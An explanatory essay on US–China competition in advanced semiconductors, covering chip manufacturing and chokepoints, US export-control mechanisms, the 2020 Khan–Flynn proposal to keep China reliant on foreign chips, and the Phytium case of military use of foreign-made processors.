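# US–China competition in semiconductors and the case for keeping China reliant on foreign advanced chips

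## What advanced chips are, who makes them and how their export is controlled

Semiconductors, or chips, are small pieces of silicon that carry out the calculations inside phones, cars, weapons and data centres. Since the late 2010s, the United States and China have competed increasingly over chips, especially the most advanced ones, which depend on a few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Chinese firms can design advanced chips but cannot yet manufacture them at the quality or in the numbers they want. The United States has exploited this weakness mainly through export controls, which ban sales abroad or require a government licence for them.

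People who favour export controls disagree about their purpose. Some want China to keep buying its advanced chips from foreign firms, because whoever supplies the chips can set conditions on their use. Others want to deny China both the chips and the machines that make them. Both positions depend on how firms make chips, which suppliers they cannot replace, and how far American law applies abroad.

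### Transistors and nodes

An advanced chip contains billions of transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on or off. Engineers wire them into circuits that add, multiply and store numbers. Training or running an AI model takes a very long series of multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers, so an AI chip consists largely of arithmetic units that work in parallel. Nvidia, the American firm that leads the AI chip market, calls its AI chips GPUs (graphics processing units) because it first sold GPUs for video games.

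Smaller transistors make calculation faster and cheaper. More of them fit on the same area, so the chip completes more multiplications per clock cycle. Each one also takes less energy to switch, which matters because heat limits how hard a chip can run and data centres pay for the electricity. A factory pays to process a whole wafer, the silicon disc on which it prints many chips at once, so fitting more transistors on each wafer has usually lowered the cost per transistor, although the newest wafers are so expensive that the saving has shrunk.

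The industry names each generation of manufacturing, called a node, after a length in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm). These lengths once roughly matched a real feature on the chip but no longer do, so transistor density is a better guide to how advanced a process is. Epoch AI, a research group, puts N3P, the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips, at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. It puts the similarly named N+3, the best process that China's leading manufacturer SMIC runs in mass production, at 113 million, about half that density.

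Which chips count as "advanced" therefore changes over time. The term refers to chips with transistors at or near the smallest size in mass production at the time. TSMC's 7 nm process was at the frontier in 2018. By early 2026 Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), and TSMC was about to follow.

### One AI chip, from design to data centre

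Nvidia designs chips such as Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, but owns no chip factory. Its engineers use specialised software that turns a description of a circuit into a layout of billions of transistors and checks that the layout will work. Nobody can do this by hand, and few companies sell the software. The software is therefore a chokepoint, an input that production requires and only a few suppliers make.

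Design is also China's strongest area. Huawei, the telecoms company, leads with its Ascend line of AI chips, and CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists Cambricon and the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu behind it. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) estimates that domestic suppliers are on course to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. That share owes much to American limits on Nvidia's sales there and to Beijing's encouragement of local chips, so it is weak evidence of quality. CEIAS notes that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training, partly because of software. Developers have spent years writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and getting used to it, and one who switches to Huawei has to redo much of that work.

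Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC, which makes chips to order for other companies. The factory, or fab, builds the chip up in layers. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the film and inspect the result, repeating the cycle dozens of times. Printing the pattern, called lithography, is the hardest step. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Fabs without them must print the finest patterns in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan are among the main makers of the other tools. A fab still depends on these firms after buying the machines, because it needs their spare parts and engineers to keep them running.

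Every wafer has some defects, and one defect in the wrong place ruins a die, the rectangle of silicon that the fab cuts from the wafer. The share of dies that work is the yield, and it falls exponentially as die area increases. If defects land at random with density *D*, a die of area *A* has none with probability e^(−*DA*). At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 20% of dies twice that size. AI chips use dies close to the largest that a fab can print, around 850 square millimetres, so a fab with a less mature process is at the greatest disadvantage in making these chips.

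A Blackwell chip joins two such dies to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack consists of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies piled on top of one another and linked to the processor through thousands of fine wires. HBM holds the numbers that the arithmetic units work on and delivers them fast enough to keep those units busy. The dies and the memory sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring. Assembling them this way is called advanced packaging, and TSMC does much of it as well. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), a forecast from the research firm IDC, puts TSMC's monthly targets at 165,000 wafers for 3 nm production and 125,000 for packaging. Server makers mount the packaged chips in racks, 72 to a rack in Nvidia's standard system, and cloud companies install the racks in data centres.

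CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped this supply chain in the early 2020s. It identified advanced chipmaking tools, materials such as photoresist, design software and licensed circuit designs as the chokepoints, and found them only in the United States and a few allies: Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Britain and Germany. Little had changed by 2026, judging by Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* and the market-research firm Counterpoint Research's quarterly figures and separate memory data, *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

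| Step | Leading suppliers and their home | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | Allied monopoly, according to Rhodium Group |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), sole seller of EUV machines | EUV prototypes, probably far from reliable, according to CEIAS |
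| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC, Piotech; foreign toolmakers hold about three quarters of the Chinese market |
| Contract manufacturing, third quarter of 2026 | TSMC 75% (Taiwan), Samsung 6% (South Korea) | SMIC 5% |
| HBM, second quarter of 2026 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% (South Korea), Micron 18% (United States) | CXMT is starting production; it has 10% of the whole DRAM market |

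The manufacturing shares cover only contract manufacturers and include both their older and advanced chips. IDC's wider count, which also includes companies that manufacture their own designs, gives TSMC 44%. TSMC's lead over its Chinese rivals is wider in advanced chips than in either count. Rhodium Group calculates that TSMC's working capacity below 7 nm is more than 11 times the combined 7 nm capacity of Huawei and SMIC. China made 40% of the world's older chips in 2025, up from 32% two years earlier, and nobody in this debate thinks it depends on foreign suppliers for those nearly as much as it does for advanced chips.

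The positions in the table are also changing. The five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China shrank about 3% a year over the seven quarters after mid-2024, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew about 36% a year. CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% in one year.

### Why AI developers need so much compute

Compute is the total amount of calculation that a company's or country's chips can do. Counting chips is a poor way to measure it because chips differ enormously in processing power. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, units of the rated processing power of Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By these estimates, Nvidia will produce about four times as many chips as Huawei but about 26 times as much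 compute. This probably understates Nvidia's lead, since the measure ignores memory and software, and Huawei's software is much less mature.

Developers use compute for three activities. The best known is training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, or weights, using an enormous body of data. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that work on one job and constantly exchange results. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, so fast links between chips can matter as much as the chips themselves.

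Before the final training run, researchers try out new designs, data mixes and training methods in many smaller runs, most of which lead nowhere. A laboratory with little compute has to choose which ideas to leave untested. The compute used for these experiments is easy to overlook because the published account of a model usually describes only the final run.

Memory speed limits how fast chips can answer users' questions, which is why high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters so much. The chips first process the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill that requires a lot of arithmetic. They then produce the answer one small piece of text (a token) at a time, a stage called decode, and must read the model's weights from memory again for every token. If each token requires reading 100 gigabytes of weights, a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second, as Nvidia's B300 does, can give each user at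 most 80 tokens a second. A chip that reads 1.6 terabytes a second, like the version of the Ascend 950 that Huawei sells for prefill, can give each user at most 16, however fast its arithmetic.

Users' demand for compute grows as a model gains customers and takes on tasks that last hours rather than seconds, so a country short of compute may train a good model and still struggle to offer it widely. Rhodium Group cites estimates that the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China had 15%. American AI firms outspent Chinese ones on data centres by five to one in 2022 and 2023, and by ten to one in 2025.

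Electricity, which holds back American data center builders, is plentiful in China. Huawei's 2025 flagship system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power, but China is still limited more by chips than by electricity.

### How an American export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for US controls on chip exports. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter has to work through these regulations in order, starting with whether they apply to the goods.

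Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything located in the United States and every item of American origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign goods with enough controlled American content. For shipments to China, that generally means more than 25% of the value, though for some sensitive items any amount is enough.

Whether a sale covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive type of good a code and, for AI chips, sets performance thresholds. Goods that fall under the regulations but are not on the list, such as most consumer products, can usually be exported without a licence. AI chips above the thresholds need a licence for China and for other countries under an American arms embargo. Since 19 November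 2026 they also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears that buyers will pass them on, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. American-owned buyers in those five countries can qualify for an exemption.

When a sale needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy, the standard officials apply to the application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, which in practice is close to a ban. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh the particular buyer, use and safeguards without presuming an answer. Both policies can apply to the same customer. For foreign-made goods going to Huawei, BIS reviews applications case by case if the goods can support only telecoms equipment below the 5G level, and presumes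 denial for the rest.

On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions on supply, security and testing. Geopolitical Monitor reported that buyers then held off because they could not tell what the department's Bureau of Industry and Security would approve.

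The Entity List restricts exports by customer rather than by product. It names foreign organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. A listed organisation typically cannot receive any item covered by the export regulations without a licence, even goods that anyone else could buy freely. When BIS added a group of 36 entities, for example, it required licences for all such items, with a presumption that applications would be denied, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

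The list's obvious weakness is that it covers only the companies it names, so a listed company's subsidiary can still buy if it is a separate legal entity and not itself listed. In September 2025, BIS wrote a rule to cover foreign firms that are at least half owned by listed parties. The rule adds those parties' stakes together, so holdings of 30% and 20% would be enough. Washington suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with Beijing, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays its start until 10 January 2027.

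The controls described so far would not stop a Taiwanese fab from making chips for a Chinese company if the chips contained nothing American, but the foreign direct product rule does. It applies American regulations to a foreign-made item if the item is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product.

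When the Chinese company Huawei designs a processor and orders it from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the chip never passes through the United States. TSMC still needs an American licence to deliver it, because its fabs, like practically every advanced fab in the world, contain machines that use American technology. The rule behind this requirement dates from 1959 and for decades applied mostly to military goods and satellites. In 2020 BIS extended it to Huawei's orders, and Chinese designers have since gradually lost access to foreign fabs for their AI chips.

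The foreign direct product rule now has several versions. The one for listed companies such as Huawei depends on the customer and covers almost any product. BIS used it to penalise the disk-drive maker Seagate for selling Huawei ordinary hard drives. The version for advanced computing depends on the chip and applies to destinations worldwide. Another covers chipmaking tools bound for certain Chinese fabs, and a foreign-made tool can fall under it just because it contains a chip from a plant that uses American technology.

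The versions for listed companies apply only where there is "knowledge" that such a company is involved, so their effectiveness depends largely on what sellers find out about their customers. It also depends on other governments tolerating American jurisdiction over their own companies' sales.

Should the United States and its allies sell China advanced chips to keep it as a customer, refuse to sell them, or leave China to build its own?

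## The 2020 proposal: sell China chips but withhold the machines that make them

In April 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn proposed selling China advanced chips but withholding the machines that make them. Their Brookings Institution paper, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020), argued that China would keep buying advanced chips for as long as it could not make them. Suppliers could then refuse to sell to buyers they feared, such as the Chinese army, while selling to everyone else. Khan and Flynn both wrote for CSET, the centre that mapped the supply chain. Several important conditions of the proposal are in the paper's endnotes. The argument has five premises, and the conclusion depends on all five.

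### Five premises

Khan and Flynn start from the premise that advanced chips make possible AI, 5G networks, autonomous drones and surveillance, as well as the supercomputers that states use for cryptography and for designing hypersonic and nuclear weapons. Nine months later, Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) estimated that a country confined to nodes older than 16 nm would pay about five times as much for its computing as one with 5 nm chips, and a country confined to nodes older than 45 nm would pay 25 times as much. Those costs would cripple anyone filling a data centre but matter far less to an army that wants a few thousand chips for missiles. Khan also worried that China could make military chips in small batches with slow electron-beam machines. The premise is therefore stronger for AI and weapons design than for weapons in general.

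Few companies can afford to make such chips. As of 2019, Khan and Flynn counted 94 chipmakers with existing or planned capacity at 180 nm, which reached mass production in 1999, but only 26 at 45 nm and 12 at 16 nm. At 5 nm there were three, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and Intel's capacity was only planned. A frontier fab already cost more than $10 billion, and only a company with enormous sales could earn that back. Because there was room for so few, a Chinese chipmaker that reached the frontier on state money would probably push out an American, Taiwanese or Korean one. Between 2014 and 2018, state support equaled more than 40% of SMIC's revenue, compared with 1% to 3% for the three leaders. But the four companies received similar amounts in dollars, and Khan and Flynn doubted that SMIC could displace the others without far more.

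China depends on foreign suppliers most heavily for chipmaking machines. Khan and Flynn preferred an estimate that these tools made up as much as 80% of the cost of building a fab, although the American industry association put them at 57% of a fab's capital spending. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the tool market, and Chinese firms about 2%. Only ASML and Nikon sold lithography machines that could mass-produce chips at 90 nm and below. The US government already required export licences for many tools but approved most applications, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*. Khan and Flynn wanted the American, Japanese and Dutch governments to start refusing licences, beginning with lithography machines for 45 nm and below.

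Without foreign tools, they argued, China would find it "nearly impossible" to build or even maintain advanced fabs. Chinese toolmakers produced only a few of the dozens of machine types a fab needs. One state chip fund spent about 65% of its first $12.7 billion on fabs and only 8% on tools and materials. SMIC had filled earlier gaps by hiring perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan's chip industry. The same approach would not work for tools, because Taiwan has few toolmakers to recruit from and export controls would make it illegal for American, Japanese and Dutch experts to help.

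The proposal's best precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker. In 2018 the United States restricted exports to it while it was still bringing machines online in a new $6 billion fab. American and Dutch toolmakers pulled out their support staff at once, and the company halted operations. The case is good evidence that a half-finished fab can fail quickly. It is weaker evidence about a fab that already runs well, or about what Chinese toolmakers could do with ten years and a guaranteed market.

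Once China had to import its advanced chips, the countries that made them could attach conditions. They could bar sales to particular buyers, such as the Chinese military (end-user controls), and to anyone who would use the chips for a forbidden purpose, such as building weapons (end-use controls). Taiwan and South Korea would have to cooperate, and CSET warned that Taiwan in particular might hesitate.

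Alongside the tool ban, Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to keep exporting advanced chips to China "for peaceful commercial purposes", because companies that could buy good foreign chips would have less reason to pay for worse domestic ones. An endnote suggests that the allies should perhaps not restrict chips at all until the tool ban had shrunk China's fabs. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) later described controls on tools and subsystems, rather than on the final product, as a "jet-engine strategy". It said the strategy could cost American and allied firms a great deal and even slow the industry's progress worldwide, but saw value in it as a way to deter a war with China.

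### What the capacity model assumes

Khan and Flynn also estimated how a tool ban would affect China's chipmaking capacity. Using a database of the world's fabs from the industry association SEMI, they calculated that if Chinese firms lost all their capacity at 45 nm and below, China's share of world capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, and its "quality-adjusted" share from 3% to 0.2%.

China's ordinary share is its portion of the wafers that the world's fabs process each month. Its adjusted share is its portion of the transistors on those wafers, calculated by multiplying each fab's monthly wafers by the number of transistors that its process fits on a wafer. By this measure, one wafer from TSMC's N3P process would count for about as much as two from SMIC's N+3. China would lose about 30% of its wafer share but more than 90% of its transistor share, because nearly all of its transistors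 came from its denser processes.

Khan and Flynn could not easily determine how much each site produced at each node, so they assumed that every site ran entirely at the most advanced node it supported. They also counted nodes that a company had only planned. Both choices probably overstate China's advanced capacity, because much of SMIC's 14 nm capacity was still only planned. China may have had less to lose than the fall from 3% suggests.

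The headline figures also assign fabs to their owner's home country, so a Samsung fab in China counts as Korean. By location, China had 22.6% of world capacity, or 6.1% after the adjustment, and foreign firms owned about half of that adjusted capacity. If the allies kept supplying those foreign fabs, China's adjusted share would fall only to 3.3%. Khan and Flynn called whether to supply them a difficult choice. One option they gave was to keep licensing existing foreign fabs that obeyed the chip controls, but refuse them upgrades.

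The model's largest assumption is that imported machines wear out and that Chinese engineers cannot keep them running. Khan and Flynn pointed to the large trade in refurbished tools as a sign that repair is difficult and expensive, but it could equally be a sign that old machines last a long time when experts maintain them. The model also does not include a timeline or a Chinese response, so 0.2% is what would be left if the ban worked completely, however long that took.

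### Leverage, and the reason to escape it

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman set out the idea that a seller can gain power over a dependent buyer. The economist Barry Eichengreen explains the book's central idea, the "influence effect": a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than it hurts itself. Leverage depends on the gap between these losses, so a country can trade on an enormous scale and still have little leverage. According to Harvard Gazette's *When Global Trade Is About More Than Money* (2025), Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

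Advanced chips are an exception that favours Washington. China has no substitute for them, and the companies that make the chips and the tools to produce them have other customers. When the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, the company's chief executive said it would ship to someone else.

Hirschman had looked at trading partners, but Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, looked at whole networks. Global networks often run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can gather information there. It can also deny its adversaries access, which they called the "chokepoint effect". They studied the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, cited their work in identifying lithography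 as China's main chokepoint. The theory fits chips, except that the most important hub is a Dutch company, so Washington needs the Dutch government's agreement or has to stretch its own law abroad, as it does with the foreign direct product rule.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives a state. A state with that advantage can cut off a flow, but it can also compel another government to change its policy or deter it from acting. Compelling and deterring require something left to threaten, and a supplier that has already stopped selling can only offer to start again.

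A buyer who knows that the seller may cut it off has good reason to find another seller or make the product itself. Farrell and Newman themselves raised the possibility that states would overuse these tools and that their targets would respond. Reinsch (2024) argues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that American controls on chipmaking machines push China to develop its own and to buy more from third countries. The objection applies to chips as well. The Washington think tank ITIF argues in *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) that blocking Nvidia's sales accelerates China's efforts to build a self-sufficient industry.

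Two months before the joint paper, Flynn (2020) had worked out a reply in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that controls on chips provoke substitution when the customer can still buy the machines to make substitutes. His example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, the builders turned to a Chinese design, the SW26010, which may have been made on imported tools. Less than a year and a half later, TaihuLight was the world's fastest supercomputer, a title it held for two years, and the Chinese chip industry had earned hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel. If the allies withheld the tools first, Chinese customers would have just as much reason to replace foreign chips but no way to do it.

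Continued sales would also weaken China's motive to make its own chips. Khan noted in 2021 that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the state spent about $15 billion a year on subsidies. As long as those buyers could get the chips they wanted abroad, Chinese fabs would miss out on most of their spending. This argument depends on buyers being free to choose, but Beijing wanted chip independence by 2030 however good foreign chips were, and it can press Chinese companies to buy domestic ones.

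The reply also raises the same problem for tools, because a country that cannot buy them has a reason to build them. Khan and Flynn were betting that China would take too long to do so. Flynn's one piece of evidence was that existing limits on tools had prompted little substitution. But officials usually granted licences for tools a generation or two behind the frontier. A fab that could buy those had little reason to try an unproven Chinese machine, but it would have one under a complete ban.

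A CSET follow-up on Chinese toolmakers was more cautious than Khan and Flynn, judging that catching up would be exceptionally difficult but "not impossible". It identified five things that could speed up the process: imported components, subsidies, copied designs, engineers returning from foreign toolmakers, and Chinese fabs willing to help refine early machines. It advised the allies to control components as well as complete tools, but component controls would not stop Chinese fabs from helping. Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find fabs that would work with them, and a ban on foreign machines gives those fabs a reason to. According to CSET's *Rewiring the Chip Landscape*, American and allied restrictions have since helped to spur Chinese toolmakers, who are gaining ground.

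### The 2021 revisions

Khan's 2021 report turned the proposal into a sequence of steps. The allies should first deny Chinese fabs the tools, materials and software they need. If that failed, they should restrict the software and licensed circuit designs that Chinese chip designers use. They should restrict chips only after one of these measures had secured China's dependence, and then only for the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies that work with the military. Khan also wanted to restrict large purchases of cloud computing, since a Chinese customer could otherwise rent chips it couldn't buy. He wanted sellers of AI chips to report who bought them and how many, which would give Washington the information that Farrell and Newman say a hub can provide.

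He had second thoughts about the 45 nm cut-off in the 2020 model. He now called it the boldest option and thought a cut-off at 28 nm or 16 nm would hold up better.

| Tools the allies refuse to sell | Cost of the chips still open to China, compared with 5 nm | Projected Chinese market for these tools, 2021 | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective at first, because SMIC already has substantial capacity |
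| For 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective, at least in the near term |
| For 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| For 5 nm and below | Less than twice | None | Effective in the long term, but perhaps too narrow to matter much |

The widest ban would cost foreign toolmakers the most, and it would cover machines that Chinese firms were already learning to make. Khan recommended controls only if all the producing countries acted together, and only on items that China could not make. To win the support of companies and allies, governments could give each affected firm research funding equal to its lost gross margin. He also suggested that Washington offer to drop the stricter controls if China ended its chip subsidies.

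The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president, backed the tool ban in March 2021. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan presume denial of export licences for EUV machines and for the most capable DUV machines, known as argon fluoride immersion tools. Like Khan, the commissioners warned against sweeping controls on ordinary chips, which could do American competitiveness more harm than good. They aimed to stay "at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries", according to NSCAI's *The Final Report*. The recommended licensing policy would have made regulators' longstanding practice official, according to Silicon UK's *US To Squeeze Chip Choke Points To Thwart China Ambitions*.

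New nodes had been arriving about every two years, so a two-generation lead meant roughly four years. Khan and Flynn estimated that Chinese fabs were already about three generations behind in 2020. A lead of exactly two generations would let them gain ground, while denying them immersion machines would keep them much further behind. The commission's goal was consistent with its recommended means only if two generations was a minimum.

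The commissioners had less faith in licensing chips. They wrote that controls on particular end uses "will not be effective at preventing technology transfer to determined adversaries". They still wanted such controls for AI chips, mainly to keep American firms out of mass surveillance. If they were right about determined adversaries, the fifth premise of the 2020 argument fails in the military cases where the argument most depends on it.

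### Reliance and denial

Khan and Flynn's plan to keep China buying chips, subject to conditions, is an early version of the reliance strategy. The denial strategy withholds chips as well as the machines that make them, to limit China's total compute. The US moved towards denial in October 2022, when it barred sales of the best AI chips to China.

*Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, calls for complete denial, with a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that chipmakers cannot expand fast enough to meet demand, so every chip that goes to China is one that an American or allied company cannot have. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* argues that the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China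 if the United States had not blocked the exports, and that the disparity in computing resources is almost certainly America's largest single advantage.

Supporters of reliance and supporters of denial both want to withhold chipmaking machines from China, but if a Chinese internet company buys ten thousand Nvidia chips, the first group sees a success and the second a failure. They disagree about whether a supplier can tell safe buyers from dangerous ones, and about whether the difference matters. If licensing officials can tell a shopping website from an army laboratory, selling to the website earns money, discourages Chinese rivals and preserves the threat of cutting off supply. But if the website can quietly rent its computers to the laboratory, or if a country's total compute is itself the danger, each peaceful sale adds to the problem.

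### The predictions

Khan and Flynn's main predictions assume that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refuse to sell tools for 45 nm and below. The three governments have gone only part of the way. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a congressional report on the sale of chipmaking tools to China, country-wide controls have kept only the most advanced tools out of the country. The 2020 paper is vague about time, but Khan's CSET briefs of 2019 and 2021 supply some dates. Together they predict that:

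- Chinese fabs cut off from foreign tools would be unable to expand at 45 nm and below. Their existing machines would gradually wear out and the fabs might have to close. Khan put the eventual limit at 90 nm.
- Chinese fabs that could still buy other tools, but not EUV machines, would get no further than 7 nm for the foreseeable future.
- China would probably need foreign chipmaking tools until at least 2029, and would take at least a decade from 2021 to develop commercial EUV machines, if it ever did.
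- The capacity that China lost would move to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, and toolmakers would lose sales at first but little in the long run.
- Restricting chips before a strict tool ban had taken effect would speed up Chinese substitution, and continued civilian sales would slow it down.
- Once China depended on imports, licensing by user and use would largely prevent it from developing many dangerous military and surveillance technologies.

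## Phytium and the Chinese military's use of foreign chips

Khan and Flynn assumed that the Chinese military needs advanced chips and that licensing officials could keep the chips away from it. Phytium, a processor designer in Tianjin, was an early test of both assumptions. It presented itself as a commercial company hoping to become a global chip giant like Intel. But in April 2021, *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* (Nakashima and Shih, 2021) reported in the Washington Post that Phytium's processors ran a supercomputer at a secretive test centre in south-west China headed by a major general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The computer simulated heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

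Phytium's engineers designed the chips with American software, and TSMC made them in Taiwan, partly with American machines. Many of the reporters' sources were anonymous former officials and analysts, but BIS acted on the same concern almost at once. On 8 April it added Phytium and six other supercomputing organisations to the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021). Four of the others were national supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The US had already listed the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and three more supercomputing centres in 2015, according to *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022). Phytium could still order from TSMC for another six years.

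TSMC said it knew of none of its products being bound for military use, Taiwan News reported. TSMC then reportedly suspended Phytium's orders. According to the South China Morning Post's *Supercomputer sanctions on China begin to bite*, Phytium had to rely on its stock of 7 nm chips, which Chinese fabs could not yet make in bulk. This is roughly how Khan and Flynn hoped dependence would work. A fab has to work with a chip's designers for months, so a company that orders its own design cannot easily conceal its identity by using a broker. But the officials acted only after Phytium had been receiving chips for years.

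### What a hypersonic simulation computes

Wind tunnels can reproduce hypersonic flight only briefly and usually with small models, and test flights are expensive and easy for other countries to watch. Engineers therefore simulate a design many times before they fly it. Their software divides the air around the vehicle into small cells and stores the pressure, temperature and velocity in each one. For each tiny time step, it calculates how much mass, momentum and energy pass between neighbouring cells, then updates every cell. At these speeds the air gets so hot that its molecules break apart, so the software must also calculate chemical reactions.

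Halving the width of the cells in a simulation usually multiplies the work by sixteen, because there are eight times as many cells and the time steps have to be half as long to keep the calculation stable. A simulation with a billion cells, a million time steps and 10,000 operations per cell at each step needs 10 billion billion operations. A processor that completes 100 billion useful operations a second would take about three years, and ten thousand of them would take about three hours if they could divide the work perfectly. In practice they take longer, because after every step each processor has to swap results with the ones that handle neighbouring cells. Designers then repeat the simulation for other shapes, speeds, altitudes and angles.

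Faster chips shorten this work, but hypersonic design is still possible with slower ones. A weapons laboratory can run coarser simulations, wait longer or use more of the older chips. According to Chen's *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons*, Ye Youda, a key scientist on a Chinese hypersonic weapon project, complained that its supercomputer was only a tenth as fast as its American counterpart. China still paraded the DF-17, a missile that carries a hypersonic glide vehicle, in October 2019, a year and a half before BIS listed Phytium.

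The listing also came too late to stop China's next supercomputers. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* reports that two machines with Chinese-designed processors had each reached a billion billion operations a second in March 2021. China has since unveiled another, Tianhe Xingyi, which presumably runs on successors to Phytium's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China uses mysterious homegrown chips for new Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer*. Because China no longer publishes its supercomputers' benchmark results, outsiders can't tell how much the loss of TSMC slowed the programme.

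### Chips in weapons and chips in data centres

Most chips inside missiles and other flying weapons are far from advanced. They have to survive shock and heat, and moving a fin or reading a sensor takes little computing. The Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, relies on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Fabs often make FPGAs with older processes, according to the Atlantic Council.

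The South China Morning Post's *How Chinese scientists rigged a low-cost AI computer chip* reports that Chinese researchers chose an Nvidia module costing a few hundred dollars to add computing power to a hypersonic engine's controller. The module has about a fiftieth of the H100's computing power, and American export controls do not cover it. The researchers noted that high-performance graphics cards need a host computer, a power supply and a radiator, which are hard to fit in a missile. Controls on data-centre chips would not have affected this project.

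A drone that recognises targets by itself needs much more computation than controlling a missile's fins does, but it runs on a battery, so it benefits from efficient and fairly advanced chips like those in phones. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes PLA researchers who think that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could run on drones and on Huawei's Kirin processors. Other researchers, at an army academy, consider DeepSeek's largest model too big for small autonomous vehicles.

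The most powerful chips stay in data centres. Isaac Harris, whose group advises national security officials on AI, said that putting a GPU into a weapon would be "a complete waste of money". He expects militaries to use GPUs for weapons research, targeting and data management (*Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, Bloomberg via The Straits Times).

The PLA publishes many of its requests for AI equipment, apparently to attract suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 of them from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to detect American ships and submarines, to produce deepfakes and to help officers choose targets. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. The study found no requests for major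 weapons systems. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, so the requests were probably for prototypes.

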